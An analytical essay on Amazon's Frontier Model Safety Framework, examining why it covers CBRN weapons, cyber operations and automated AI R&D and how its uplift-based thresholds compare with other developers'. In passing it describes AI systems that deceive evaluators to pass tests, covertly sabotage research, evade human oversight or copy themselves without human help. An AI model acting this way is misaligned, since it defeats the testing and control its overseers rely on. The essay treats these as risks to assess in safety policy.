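# The three risk domains in Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and where they came from

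## What Amazon published in 2025 and why

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. The eight-page document sets rules for deciding when one of the company's most advanced AI models is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. It covers three risk domains, which are kinds of severe harm for which Amazon sets a limit and runs tests. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a model might guide someone through making and using one. The second is offensive cyber operations, because malicious people might use a model to break into digital systems and do harm. The third is automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D), in which AI systems build further AI systems in place of people. This could speed up the development of models that are more dangerous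 in the other two domains.

Amazon develops AI models in both its cloud subsidiary, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). The Titan models came first, then the Nova series, and then Ergo, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Amazon also sells access to models, many of them from other developers, through an AWS product called Amazon Bedrock. The week of Ergo's launch, Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's foundational models, referred to models "built by Amazon or by our partners", as Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The framework applies only to models that Amazon itself develops.

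### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. "Frontier" here means roughly as capable as the best models in existence. Twelve companies had published such rules by December 2025, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Amazon thanks it for feedback on the framework.)

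Most of these frameworks work in much the same way. The developer picks a domain, such as biological weapons, and works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe there. It then sets a threshold in advance, describing what a model would have to be able to do before that contribution became a serious worry. Before release, testers try to get the model to perform as well as possible on tasks related to the threshold, since a weaker test would miss abilities that a determined user might find later. If the model falls short of the threshold, the developer can release it with the usual protections. If the model reaches it, the developer holds the model back, adds safeguards (such as filters on questions and answers, or tighter security around the model's files) and tests again to see whether people can still use the dangerous ability. The developer releases the model only once it judges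 that they can't.

The choice of domains determines which dangers the later steps can catch, because a danger outside those domains gets no threshold or test.

Amazon's thresholds, like those of most developers, describe a model's abilities rather than the harm it might cause. A developer could instead limit harm directly, which is what people care about in the end, with a rule such as "no model may raise the yearly chance of a successful bioweapon attack by more than so much". But nobody knows how to measure that chance reliably, whereas testers can measure, at least roughly, how well a model coaches a novice through a laboratory procedure. Amazon described the abilities in words, without numbers, which leaves a good deal to the developer's own judgement. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group the Future of Life Institute, concluded that company frameworks have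 "weak teeth", in part because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

The three best-known frameworks are all older than Amazon's. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It requires stronger protections for any model that crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The current version, from April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called High and Critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and built it around thresholds called Critical Capability Levels.

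### What Amazon had promised in Seoul

Amazon had promised to publish such a framework. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The central one was that each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France.

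Amazon attributes the framework to the Seoul commitments. On the first page it presents the framework as consistent with its endorsement of those commitments, and it repeats this in a later article, *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*. It also cites one of its leadership principles, "Success and Scale Bring Broad Responsibility". The Paris deadline can explain why the framework appeared in February 2025, but this principle can't, because Amazon adopted it in 2021.

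What did the signatories have to put in their frameworks? The full text, of which there is a copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered commitments. The ones that matter most here are these:

- Companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
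- They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they mitigate it, and they explain how they decided on those thresholds, with specific examples of situations that would be intolerable.
- They describe how they will choose and apply mitigations, and what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. "In the extreme", they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- They assign roles and resources inside the company, report publicly on how they carry all this out, and explain what part outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society play, if any.

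The signatories agreed to address "severe risks" without listing risk domains, and left each company to decide which risks those were. The text does not mention biological weapons or AI that automates AI research. It does mention cybersecurity, but as something companies should spend money on to protect their own unreleased models from theft, rather than as the risk of a model helping a hacker.

That freedom had some soft limits. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, and keep them consistent with international agreements those governments had joined. Governments were more specific in their own statement at the same summit, in which 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological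 and chemical weapons as an example. But this was an agreement among states on joint work, and Amazon cites only the company commitments.

The signatories used this freedom to cover different risks. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Meta covers two areas (cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks), while Google DeepMind covers five, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Only ten of the original sixteen signatories are on METR's list, so some don't seem to have published a framework at all. The Seoul commitments therefore explain why Amazon published a framework, and the timing, but not why it covers these three domains.

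### What is in the document

The eight-page framework has an introductory page, four numbered parts and an appendix. The three domains and their thresholds take up one page. The appendix takes up three pages and describes Amazon's existing security practices for its staff, data centres, chips and software.

Part 1 sets one threshold for each domain, which Amazon calls a Critical Capability Threshold. This is simpler than some other companies' systems. OpenAI has two levels per domain, with stricter requirements at the higher one, and Anthropic had two for CBRN weapons in the version that METR compared.

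In Part 2, Amazon commits to a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the most a model can do in each domain, and a "safeguards evaluation" to check whether the protections around the model are good enough. It will run both before deployment, and will test deployed models again before any major update that could make them meaningfully more capable.

Part 3 describes what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Amazon divides the response into safety measures, which should stop users from drawing the dangerous ability out of a released model, and security measures, which should stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or switching off its guardrails. The safety measures are screening of training data, training the model towards the behaviour Amazon wants, filters on inputs and outputs, resistance to malicious retraining by customers, and procedures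 for responding to incidents. Amazon labels these "current" mitigations, meaning that it already used them for models that had crossed no threshold. It mostly leaves open what it would add for a model that had crossed one, although it mentions that more advanced security approaches are in development.

If the safeguards are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found better ones. The framework does not define "appropriate" safeguards. It comes closest to a standard in a bracketed example about preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability.

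Part 4 covers governance. The team that runs the tests reports any model over a threshold to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team developing the model. Amazon's senior leadership then reviews and approves the mitigations, reads the safeguards evaluation and makes a "go/no-go decision". Outside experts may help with the testing but have no say in the release. Amazon promises to publish information about its safety and security evaluation when it launches a frontier model.

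METR lists nine elements that frontier safety frameworks tend to share, and finds eight of them in Amazon's. The missing element is a set of conditions for halting development, which eight of the twelve companies on METR's list have, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon commits to withholding a dangerous model from public deployment but does not mention stopping work on one, although the Seoul text includes a commitment "not to develop or deploy". The omission matters because a company can use a model internally for a long time without releasing it to the public.

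### Whether Amazon has revised it

Amazon published the framework as part of the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), an account from inside the company. The framework is undated, but its file name fits that timing: it ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like 7 and 9 February. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* (2025) links to the framework, so it was public by that month at the latest.

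Amazon called the framework "a living document" and promised to revisit it "at least annually" and to update it as needed, including when there were significant technological developments. As of early December 2026, twenty-two months after publication, no revised version can be found.

Amazon was still relying on the original version late in 2025. That autumn it answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects reports from AI companies on how they manage risk. Amazon's answers, published as the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), name the same three domains and link repeatedly to the February file. In December METR listed the framework without a version number, alongside version 2.2 of Anthropic's, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. In January 2026 Krishna and colleagues tested a new Nova model under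 the same framework. AWS's *Generative AI development disclosure* also lists the three domains, but it is undated and therefore weaker evidence.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. Anthropic's had reached version 3.0 by then. The list did not include Amazon, though that may only be because the institute does not grade the company.

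This does not prove that Amazon broke its promise. It undertook to *revisit* the text every year and change it where necessary, so a review that ended with no changes would satisfy the wording. It is not known whether Amazon held such a review. The unchanged text is harder to reconcile with the other half of the promise, about technological developments, because AI has advanced considerably since February 2025 and Amazon has since released an open-weights model, a kind of release the framework does not cover. Amazon's public position has also changed little. When the industry was arguing about a slowdown in September 2026, a spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models when they are ready and safe, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

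California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). If the law's definitions cover Amazon and its models, the February 2025 text is overdue for an update. No separate Amazon framework written for the California law has been found.

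## The reasons Amazon gives for choosing these three

Readers have to piece together Amazon's reasons for its list from a handful of sentences on the first two pages of the framework. Only one of these sentences looks like a rule for choosing. It lists three conditions: a risk must be severe, be "unique to frontier AI models as they scale", and need tests and protections beyond the ordinary ones.

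Further on, Amazon says the listed capabilities could cause "severe public safety risks" and do "significant harm to the public if misused". The harm therefore has to reach people other than the user. The words "if misused" also suggest that Amazon had in mind people misusing a model, rather than a model causing harm on its own.

Amazon uses these conditions to describe what the framework is about, and nowhere reports that it checked a longer list of risks against them, so calling them criteria is a bit generous. But they are the only general reasons it gives for choosing the three domains.

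### A sentence or two for each domain

Amazon's other reasons are short and specific to each domain. CBRN weapons and cyber operations each get one sentence on how malicious people might use a model and one on uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with internet search and other existing resources. Only the first sentence gives a reason for including the domain, since the one on uplift explains how Amazon will judge a model.

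Amazon also gives automated AI R&D two sentences. It first writes that automation could speed up work on AI capabilities "that will be critical for solving global challenges", and then that it could speed up the arrival of models with "enhanced CBRN, Offensive Cybersecurity, or other severe risks". Amazon mentions no benefits for the other two domains, which is odd, because knowledge of pathogens also serves vaccine research, and people who defend networks look for the same flaws as people who attack them. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), who work at Amazon, later noted in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* that language models can speed up harmless laboratory work while making misuse easier.

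One possible explanation is that the organisations most likely to automate AI research are AI developers, including Amazon, whereas a weapon or a cyberattack is the work of a malicious outsider. But Amazon doesn't say how the benefit should count, so a reader can't tell whether counting it made the threshold more lenient.

Amazon could have made a fuller case by starting with a threat scenario for each risk. For biological weapons, the scenario would describe a person (say, a biology graduate who has never grown a virus), the step at which that person would normally fail, how a model could get them past it, and roughly how many people might die. Amazon could then have estimated how likely the scenario was, done the same for other risks, and set a cutoff for which ones to include. The CBRN threshold gives only the outline of a scenario, in which a non-expert ends up with a working weapon,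 and leaves out the steps in between. Amazon acknowledges that there are "other severe risks" but doesn't name them. It also doesn't compare candidate risks, estimate how likely or how bad any of them is, or explain why it stops at three.

None of the framework's sixteen footnotes is used to show that a domain is dangerous enough to include. One links to the Seoul commitments, and thirteen support the appendix on Amazon's security practices. The other two link to the same briefing on types of safety test from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon and other frontier developers share safety practices.

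The framework contains no threat model, though Amazon may have done threat modelling privately. Amazon says it is "committed to partnering with governments, domain experts, and industry peers" on threat modelling, but it lists this among its efforts to develop further safety measures.

### Where the other risks go

Amazon leaves the remaining risks to its wider work on "responsible AI", which covers what the framework calls "eight key dimensions". The framework does not name them. Amazon does so in its answers to the OECD:

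- fairness, which concerns how a model treats different groups of people
- explainability, or whether people can understand why it produced an output
- privacy and security
- safety, which covers harmful outputs and misuse
- controllability, or whether people can monitor and steer the system
- veracity and robustness, meaning that answers are true and stay true when the input is strange or hostile
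- governance
- transparency

Most of these dimensions are qualities Amazon wants a model to have, so they aren't a second list of dangers. In *Building trust into AI*, an article on Amazon's research site, the senior scientist Jwala Dhamala says that for each dimension, testers look for prompts that lead a model to break Amazon's policies and also check that it doesn't refuse harmless requests.

Amazon's ordinary safety measures and its framework cover some of the same subjects. Amazon reported that the testing company PRISM Eval measured how many attempts it took to get harmful content out of Nova Premier, in categories that included weapons, hate and defamation. Amazon's ordinary policies also prohibit writing malware, with exceptions for security testing. Ordinary testing mostly checks whether a model will refuse, while the framework is concerned with what the model could do for someone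 who got past the refusal. Amazon may therefore test for and filter a risk outside the three domains, but for that risk it has not set in advance a level of ability at which it must hold the model back.

### Six risks tried against the conditions

Amazon must mean something like the *extra* danger from frontier models is unique, because only a very capable model could coach a beginner through steps that a search engine can't. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks both concern uplift beyond existing tools. A strict reading of "unique" would exclude these two of Amazon's three domains, since people made such weapons and broke into computers long before frontier models existed.

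The table shows how the conditions apply to Amazon's three domains and to three other risks Amazon might have considered, and whether each harm depends on someone misusing the model. The entries are judgements, and Amazon has not published its own for comparison.

| Risk | Severe harm to the public? | Unique to frontier models? | Special tests and safeguards? | Needs a misuser? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
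| CBRN weapons | Yes | Only the uplift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes, for some targets | Only the uplift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI R&D | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale persuasion | Uncertain | Only the uplift | Yes | Usually | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |

CBRN weapons and cyberattacks meet Amazon's criteria on the more charitable reading, although Amazon treats four kinds of weapon as one risk, and a nuclear bomb needs scarce material that no model can supply. The requirement for special tests and safeguards does little to narrow the choice of risks, because nearly every serious risk takes some expertise to test for, and the safeguards Amazon gives as examples are ones it already uses for harmful content in general.

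Child sexual abuse material is the clearest exclusion, and a sensible one under the conditions. The harm is grave, but image generators far weaker than frontier models can already produce such material, so the danger doesn't depend on models becoming more capable. A capability threshold would also make little sense, because a company couldn't tolerate any lower level of help. Amazon deals with the problem elsewhere. In its OECD answers, it names Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, among the organisations it works with on risk.

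Large-scale persuasion is harder to exclude on these grounds. Propaganda predates AI, but so does hacking, and a model that argues with millions of people individually might make propaganda more dangerous, much as models might make hacking more dangerous. Testers could measure the effect with the kind of controlled trial Amazon describes for uplift, comparing people who have talked to the model with people who haven't. Amazon could still reject persuasion as not severe enough, but it would then have to specify a threshold, and it gives none in deaths or financial losses.

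Loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system acting outside human direction, fits the conditions better than two of the domains Amazon chose. It could be catastrophic, it requires a capable AI system, and it calls for unusual tests because a deceptive model would try to pass them. Only the words "if misused" exclude it. Those words also fit automated AI R&D poorly, since a developer could automate its research with good intentions and still produce a more dangerous model.

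The conditions can produce Amazon's three domains if they are interpreted in a particular way. This interpretation takes "unique" to refer to uplift and "public safety" to mean physical harm and damage to infrastructure, which excludes persuasion. It also makes misuse a requirement, which excludes loss of control but keeps automated AI R&D, because some developer might misuse it. Amazon doesn't spell out any of these choices, and someone who started from the conditions without knowing the list could as easily arrive at two domains (automated AI R&D and loss of control) or at five.

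One respectable reason for leaving out both persuasion and loss of control is that testers can't yet measure them well enough to set a threshold. Meta gives a similar reason in version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which identifies outcomes that may be catastrophic but need more research and threat modelling "before they can be rigorously measured" and join its main list. Amazon doesn't offer this reason for what its framework leaves out. Dhamala observes that there are few established benchmarks for detecting deception over weeks or months of conversation, but she was talking about ordinary responsible AI testing.

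### What Amazon has added since

Amazon has had several chances to explain its choice further. The most direct was the first question in the OECD questionnaire, about how the organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk. Amazon answered that it does so through the framework and referred readers to the page of thresholds. Later in the questionnaire, it names "three critical risk domains" without explaining why it chose them.

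*Building trust into AI* gives a little more explanation. It quotes Tong Wang, an Amazon scientist who works on frontier risks, describing them as "systemic risks that could take down entire systems", and adds that AI could enable nonexperts to cause catastrophic harm in these cases. This is a real reason to worry about weapons and cyberattacks in particular, because a lack of skill has so far helped to limit both. But it doesn't justify including automated AI R&D, which the article doesn't mention.

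The same article explains much more fully how Amazon finds ordinary risks. Claire O'Brien Rajkumar, who leads the responsible AI policy and product team, says her team starts with what a product group wants to launch and maps the possible harms against the eight dimensions. For an image generator, those harms might include deepfakes, disturbing pictures, and images that always show doctors as white men. The team then turns each risk into a policy. Amazon gives no comparable account of how it chose CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI R&D.

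Only the Nova reports contain a substantially new argument, which concerns automated AI R&D. In the Nova Premier report, Krishna and colleagues write that models able to run machine-learning experiments on their own could set off cycles "where each new model boosts the next with minimal human oversight". They add that if those cycles are "misaligned", they create openings for covert sabotage. They repeated the passage word for word six months later in the Nova 2.0 Lite report.

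Both reports give these hazards as the reason the framework includes the domain, but the framework mentions neither misaligned research cycles nor sabotage. In the framework, Amazon worries that faster research would produce more dangerous models. The reports' newer argument is about loss of control, and Amazon's testing partly reflects it. When METR reviewed Nova Premier, evaluators looked for early signs of sabotage and strategic deception in fictional research scenarios and saw none. If Amazon accepts the newer argument, it is hard to see why the framework has no separate threshold for loss of control.

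### Whether Amazon owed an argument

Amazon could argue that it doesn't need to make a new case for its list, because specialists had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for years and other frontier developers had already put similar domains in their own frameworks. Amazon is not an authority on pandemics, and a list it worked out alone might well have been worse. There is also a safety reason for saying little, since a detailed scenario for a biological attack could help someone carry one out.

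Shared risk categories also make it easier to compare companies' policies and the safety of their models. METR can compare twelve companies' policies partly because they cover many of the same risks, and a test that one developer uses for biology or AI research can also be used on another developer's model.

This is a good defence of the domains Amazon included, but a much weaker defence of leaving others out, because people can agree that biological weapons matter without agreeing that persuasion doesn't. When METR described the policies of Amazon's peers that it studied in August 2024, it gave four examples of dangerous capabilities with thresholds: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI R&D and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without human help. Amazon has no threshold for autonomous replication and does not say why.

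The gain in comparability is also smaller than it looks, because two companies that both test for cyber ability can set very different thresholds. When they describe those thresholds only in words, as Amazon does, the same model may pass at one company and fail at the other.

A company that relies on experts should also name them. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on the framework as a whole but cites nobody for the choice of domains, so outsiders have nothing to check. This matters where oversight depends mostly on disclosure. In its analysis of Senate Bill 53, the California Assembly described the bill as a light-touch approach that relies on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Amazon wrote its framework before that bill became law, but it had already promised in Seoul to explain how it decided on its thresholds. Although that promise doesn't strictly cover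 the choice of domains, Amazon could have explained in a paragraph whose judgement it relied on and which risks it considered and left out.

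## The weapons and cyber thresholds

Amazon defines its thresholds more specifically than it explains its choice of domains. For CBRN weapons and cyber operations, it bases the threshold on uplift, the extra help a model gives a human attacker. A model could therefore know a great deal about pathogens and stay under the CBRN threshold if an attacker could get equally useful help from a search engine. The two thresholds are hard to interpret without knowing how researchers measure uplift.

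### How a trial measures uplift

The usual method is a controlled trial, borrowed from medicine. Researchers recruit volunteers and split them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time, but only one can use the AI model. The other, the control group, has only internet search or some other existing resource. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large difference in results probably comes from the model and not from one group having more talented people.

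Amazon describes uplift studies this way in a footnote that cites the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of safety test. The Forum's example is a biology trial in which the control group has only web search, and both groups attempt particular steps of a dangerous procedure rather than all of it.

Suppose 200 volunteers with no specialist training attempt a harmless laboratory task that takes the same skills as a dangerous one. (The figures in this example are invented, both here and where it returns below.) Of the 100 who have internet search, 10 succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 who have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or 2.5 as a ratio of the two success rates.

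Chance could still account for much of this difference. With 100 people in each group, the true uplift could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5 to 25 percentage points (the 95% confidence interval). Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, and the median study had only 110 participants in total. With 55 people in each group and the same success rates as above, the range would be about 1 to 29 points, so a trial of ordinary size might not distinguish a trivial uplift from a very large one.

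The interviewees described other problems that bear on Amazon's thresholds. Real attackers don't volunteer, so researchers study students or professionals, who have different motives. People in the control group can cheat by using a chatbot. Volunteers who have never used AI may get little out of a model that would help them a lot after six months' practice. And a trial has to concentrate on a few routes to an attack, so finding no uplift on those doesn't rule out uplift on others. The last three problems tend to make a model look safer than it is.

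### What counts as "material"

Amazon gives no number at which uplift becomes material. In the example above, the framework doesn't specify whether 15 percentage points is enough, or whether to use the 15 points or the ratio of 2.5. The choice matters because a rise from 60% to 75% is also 15 points, but the ratio is only 1.25. A rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand is fivefold, but less than half a percentage point.

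The word "material" may come from the law. In US securities law, roughly speaking, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. By analogy, uplift would be material if a reasonable person would think it important when deciding whether to release the model. That definition would be circular, because the threshold was supposed to settle whether to release the model.

Amazon is not unusual here. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds says that the Forum's members all describe the uplift that worries them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It acknowledges that such vague words make companies hard to compare, and suggests that the industry agree on a definition. In a 2025 comparison of frameworks, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular test results.

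Some developers have tried numerical thresholds, mostly for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the version in force when Amazon published its own, a model reaches the Medium level for cybersecurity if it makes attackers more productive by a set amount, which OpenAI suggests could be more than halving the time they need for key tasks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets a cyber level for models that cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

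In METR's March 2025 comparison, the closest thing to a numerical threshold for biological weapons is in a draft from xAI, which suggested pass marks on public tests of biological knowledge. The illustrative mark on one virology test was 15%, compared with the average expert virologist's score of 22.1%. A pass mark is easy to check, but it measures how well a model answers questions, and a person with a knowledgeable model may still fail at the lab work.

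There is a decent argument for leaving the number out. The size of an uplift depends heavily on the task, the time allowed and the people taking part, so a company could get under a fixed limit of, say, 10 points by choosing a harder task that everyone fails. Amazon also expects to combine several kinds of test in most cases, and a single number from one trial couldn't reflect them all. But it could have specified the task, the volunteers and the limit together, or given an example of a result that would meet the threshold. Without either, an outsider who saw every test result couldn't say whether Amazon had applied its threshold correctly.

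### The comparison with other tools

Amazon counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This is sensible up to a point, since a model that only repeats published information adds little danger. But other AI models are also publicly available tools. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool but doesn't say whether a competitor's chatbot counts.

Suppose that uplift is measured against what people can already do with other companies' models. In the invented example, 10% of people succeed with internet search alone. A competitor's model raises that to 13%, another company's model raises it to 16%, and further releases each add three points until Amazon's model brings it to 25%. Each company can conclude that its own uplift is immaterial because it added only three points, even though the success rate has risen from 10% to 25%. An expert interviewed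 by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

A defender of Amazon's wording could argue that holding back one model achieves little when people can already use another that is nearly as good. This is hard to dispute for a single release, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry because every company can justify its own release by pointing to the others' models.

The alternative is to fix the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in the version in force in February 2025, compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Google's baseline for its CBRN level is having no generative AI, and its baseline for a tenfold reduction in the cost of cyberattacks is the AI technology and tools of 2024. OpenAI first gave textbooks and search engines as undated examples of existing resources for CBRN,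 but switched to the tools available in 2021 in its April 2025 revision. From then on, Amazon was the only one of the four whose weapons baseline could rise as other companies' models improved.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed baselines may become too rigid as the world changes, and leaves open whether to use them. They are also difficult to test against, because evaluators can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison is hard to make in practice and says the date is meant to clarify the concept. Even so, with a fixed date, evaluators at least know to lean towards counting a model's help with an attack that other companies' models have already made easier.

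### The CBRN threshold

Amazon states the CBRN threshold in one sentence, which contains four conditions:

- The model can give "expert-level, interactive instruction".
- This instruction amounts to "material uplift" over other public research and tools.
- The person receiving it is "a non-subject matter expert".
- The person could then "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon".

"Interactive instruction" describes the help a tutor gives, such as looking at what a learner has done and explaining why it failed. A book can set out a procedure but can't give this feedback, which is also the kind of help that a search engine is worst at giving. For someone untrained in biology, the main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI had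 made a similar point in 2023, when it listed tacit knowledge (what practitioners know how to do but rarely write down) among the kinds of help that would concern it.

The wording of Amazon's threshold fits less well if the model does the work itself. OpenAI's highest CBRN level includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole process without a person. Such a model wouldn't be instructing anyone, so Amazon's evaluators would have to go beyond the wording to treat it as over the threshold, though they presumably would.

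Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be almost anyone, from a person who left school at sixteen to a chemist with a doctorate who has never worked with a virus. These two people would get very different results in a trial. Other developers describe the person more narrowly. Anthropic means someone with a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, and assumes that they have funding and up to a year. OpenAI gives an introductory undergraduate biology course as its example for the High level. Google refers to a "low-resourced actor", which describes the person's means rather than their skill. Amazon doesn't specify time or money, although a model that is no use to someone with only a weekend might be decisive if they had a year.

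Amazon's wording also leaves out experts. At OpenAI's High level, a model that enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat also counts, even if it doesn't help beginners. A model could help a trained biologist make something worse than any known agent without meeting Amazon's threshold, as long as it didn't also enable a non-expert to produce a weapon. Anthropic's and Google's thresholds had the same gap in February 2025. The Frontier Model Forum reported that spring that its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people.

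"Reliably" makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model has to produce a high success rate as well as a big improvement. In the invented example, only a quarter of the people with the model succeeded, so Amazon could decide that the uplift of 15 points was material and still put the model below the threshold. A model would also fall below it if 85% of people succeeded with internet search and 90% with the model, because the model would have contributed little.

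The Forum considers reliability a useful addition because it ties the threshold to what people could do outside a test, and it lists Amazon and Meta as the two members that include it. A serious objection is that an attacker may need to succeed only once. At the rates in the example, if 20 people tried, we would expect two to succeed without the model and five with it. Three additional weapons would be a catastrophe, even though each of the 20 people was more likely to fail than to succeed.

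Amazon's threshold also requires that the person be able to produce *and* deploy the weapon, so a model that helped only with production would stay below it. OpenAI's High level requires only that someone can create the threat. Anthropic used two wordings in the same document. The summary table has "create/obtain and deploy", while the detailed definition in the appendix has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Read literally, the appendix sets a much lower threshold, since help with any one of the three would be enough.

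No trial can safely cover the whole chain from production to deployment, so testers have to study separate steps and judge their combined effect. Small gains on each step can produce a large gain overall. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack takes five independent steps and that a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each one. The chance of finishing is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%. A model that raises the chance for each step to 80% raises the chance of finishing to about 33%. A tester who looked at one step at a time could easily miss this fourfold increase. But as the Forum points out, someone with good information still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so success in a test may overstate what an attacker could really do.

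Amazon sets no minimum scale of harm in this threshold. A crude chemical device that injured a few people would still be a CBRN weapon, whereas Google's level refers to a "mass casualty event". The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In this one respect Amazon's threshold is easier to reach than the others, although the framework's general references to severe risk suggest that Amazon had larger harms in mind.

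Amazon sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Because it refers to "a" CBRN weapon, a model that brought any of the four within reach would cross the threshold. The result therefore depends on the easiest of the four, which will rarely be a nuclear weapon. OpenAI observed in 2023 that biological and chemical threats were especially worrying because their material requirements are less onerous. However, a combined threshold doesn't show which weapon a model could help with, and a model that is dangerous in biology may need different safeguards from one that is dangerous in chemistry.

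In February 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Of the four, Google DeepMind (2024) had covered only biosecurity in the first version of its framework, and OpenAI narrowed its category to biological and chemical weapons two months after Amazon published. The Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon's CBRN threshold in a table of biological thresholds, which suggests that readers in the industry took biology to be its main subject.

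### The cyber threshold

The attacker in Amazon's cyber threshold is better trained than the one in its CBRN threshold. The cyber attacker is "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Amazon doesn't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that, as Google notes, people with limited expertise can already carry out harmful attacks on poorly defended organisations, so it would be a bigger change if moderately skilled people could do what only top specialists can do now.

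The choice of attacker could easily decide the outcome of a test. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted cybersecurity challenges, half of them with access to AI models. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices but by only 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

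If this pattern is real, a company that tests moderately skilled people will tend to find less uplift than one that tests beginners. The evidence is weak, because most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. The trial is also limited evidence of how dangerous models are in late 2026, since participants used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, so the trial measured the models with their guardrails on, while Amazon's maximal capability evaluation calls for testing without them.

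With the model's help, this person must be able to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a computer system do what its owner doesn't want. "New" excludes flaws that are already public. The framework doesn't define "high-value", which could refer to the price a flaw would fetch or to the damage it could do. Amazon's evaluators therefore have to decide for themselves whether a flaw in a little-used office program, for example, would count. OpenAI used the term "high-value exploits" in 2023 for exploits (methods or programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) that are scarce, generally work against well-defended platforms, and are easy for attackers to put to use.

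The person must also be able to "automate the development and exploitation of such vulnerabilities". The wording is odd, because attackers develop exploits, not vulnerabilities, and Amazon probably meant the development of exploits. The word "automate" also sets a higher standard than the CBRN threshold, which a model can meet through good teaching alone, because teaching someone to attack a system by hand would not be enough.

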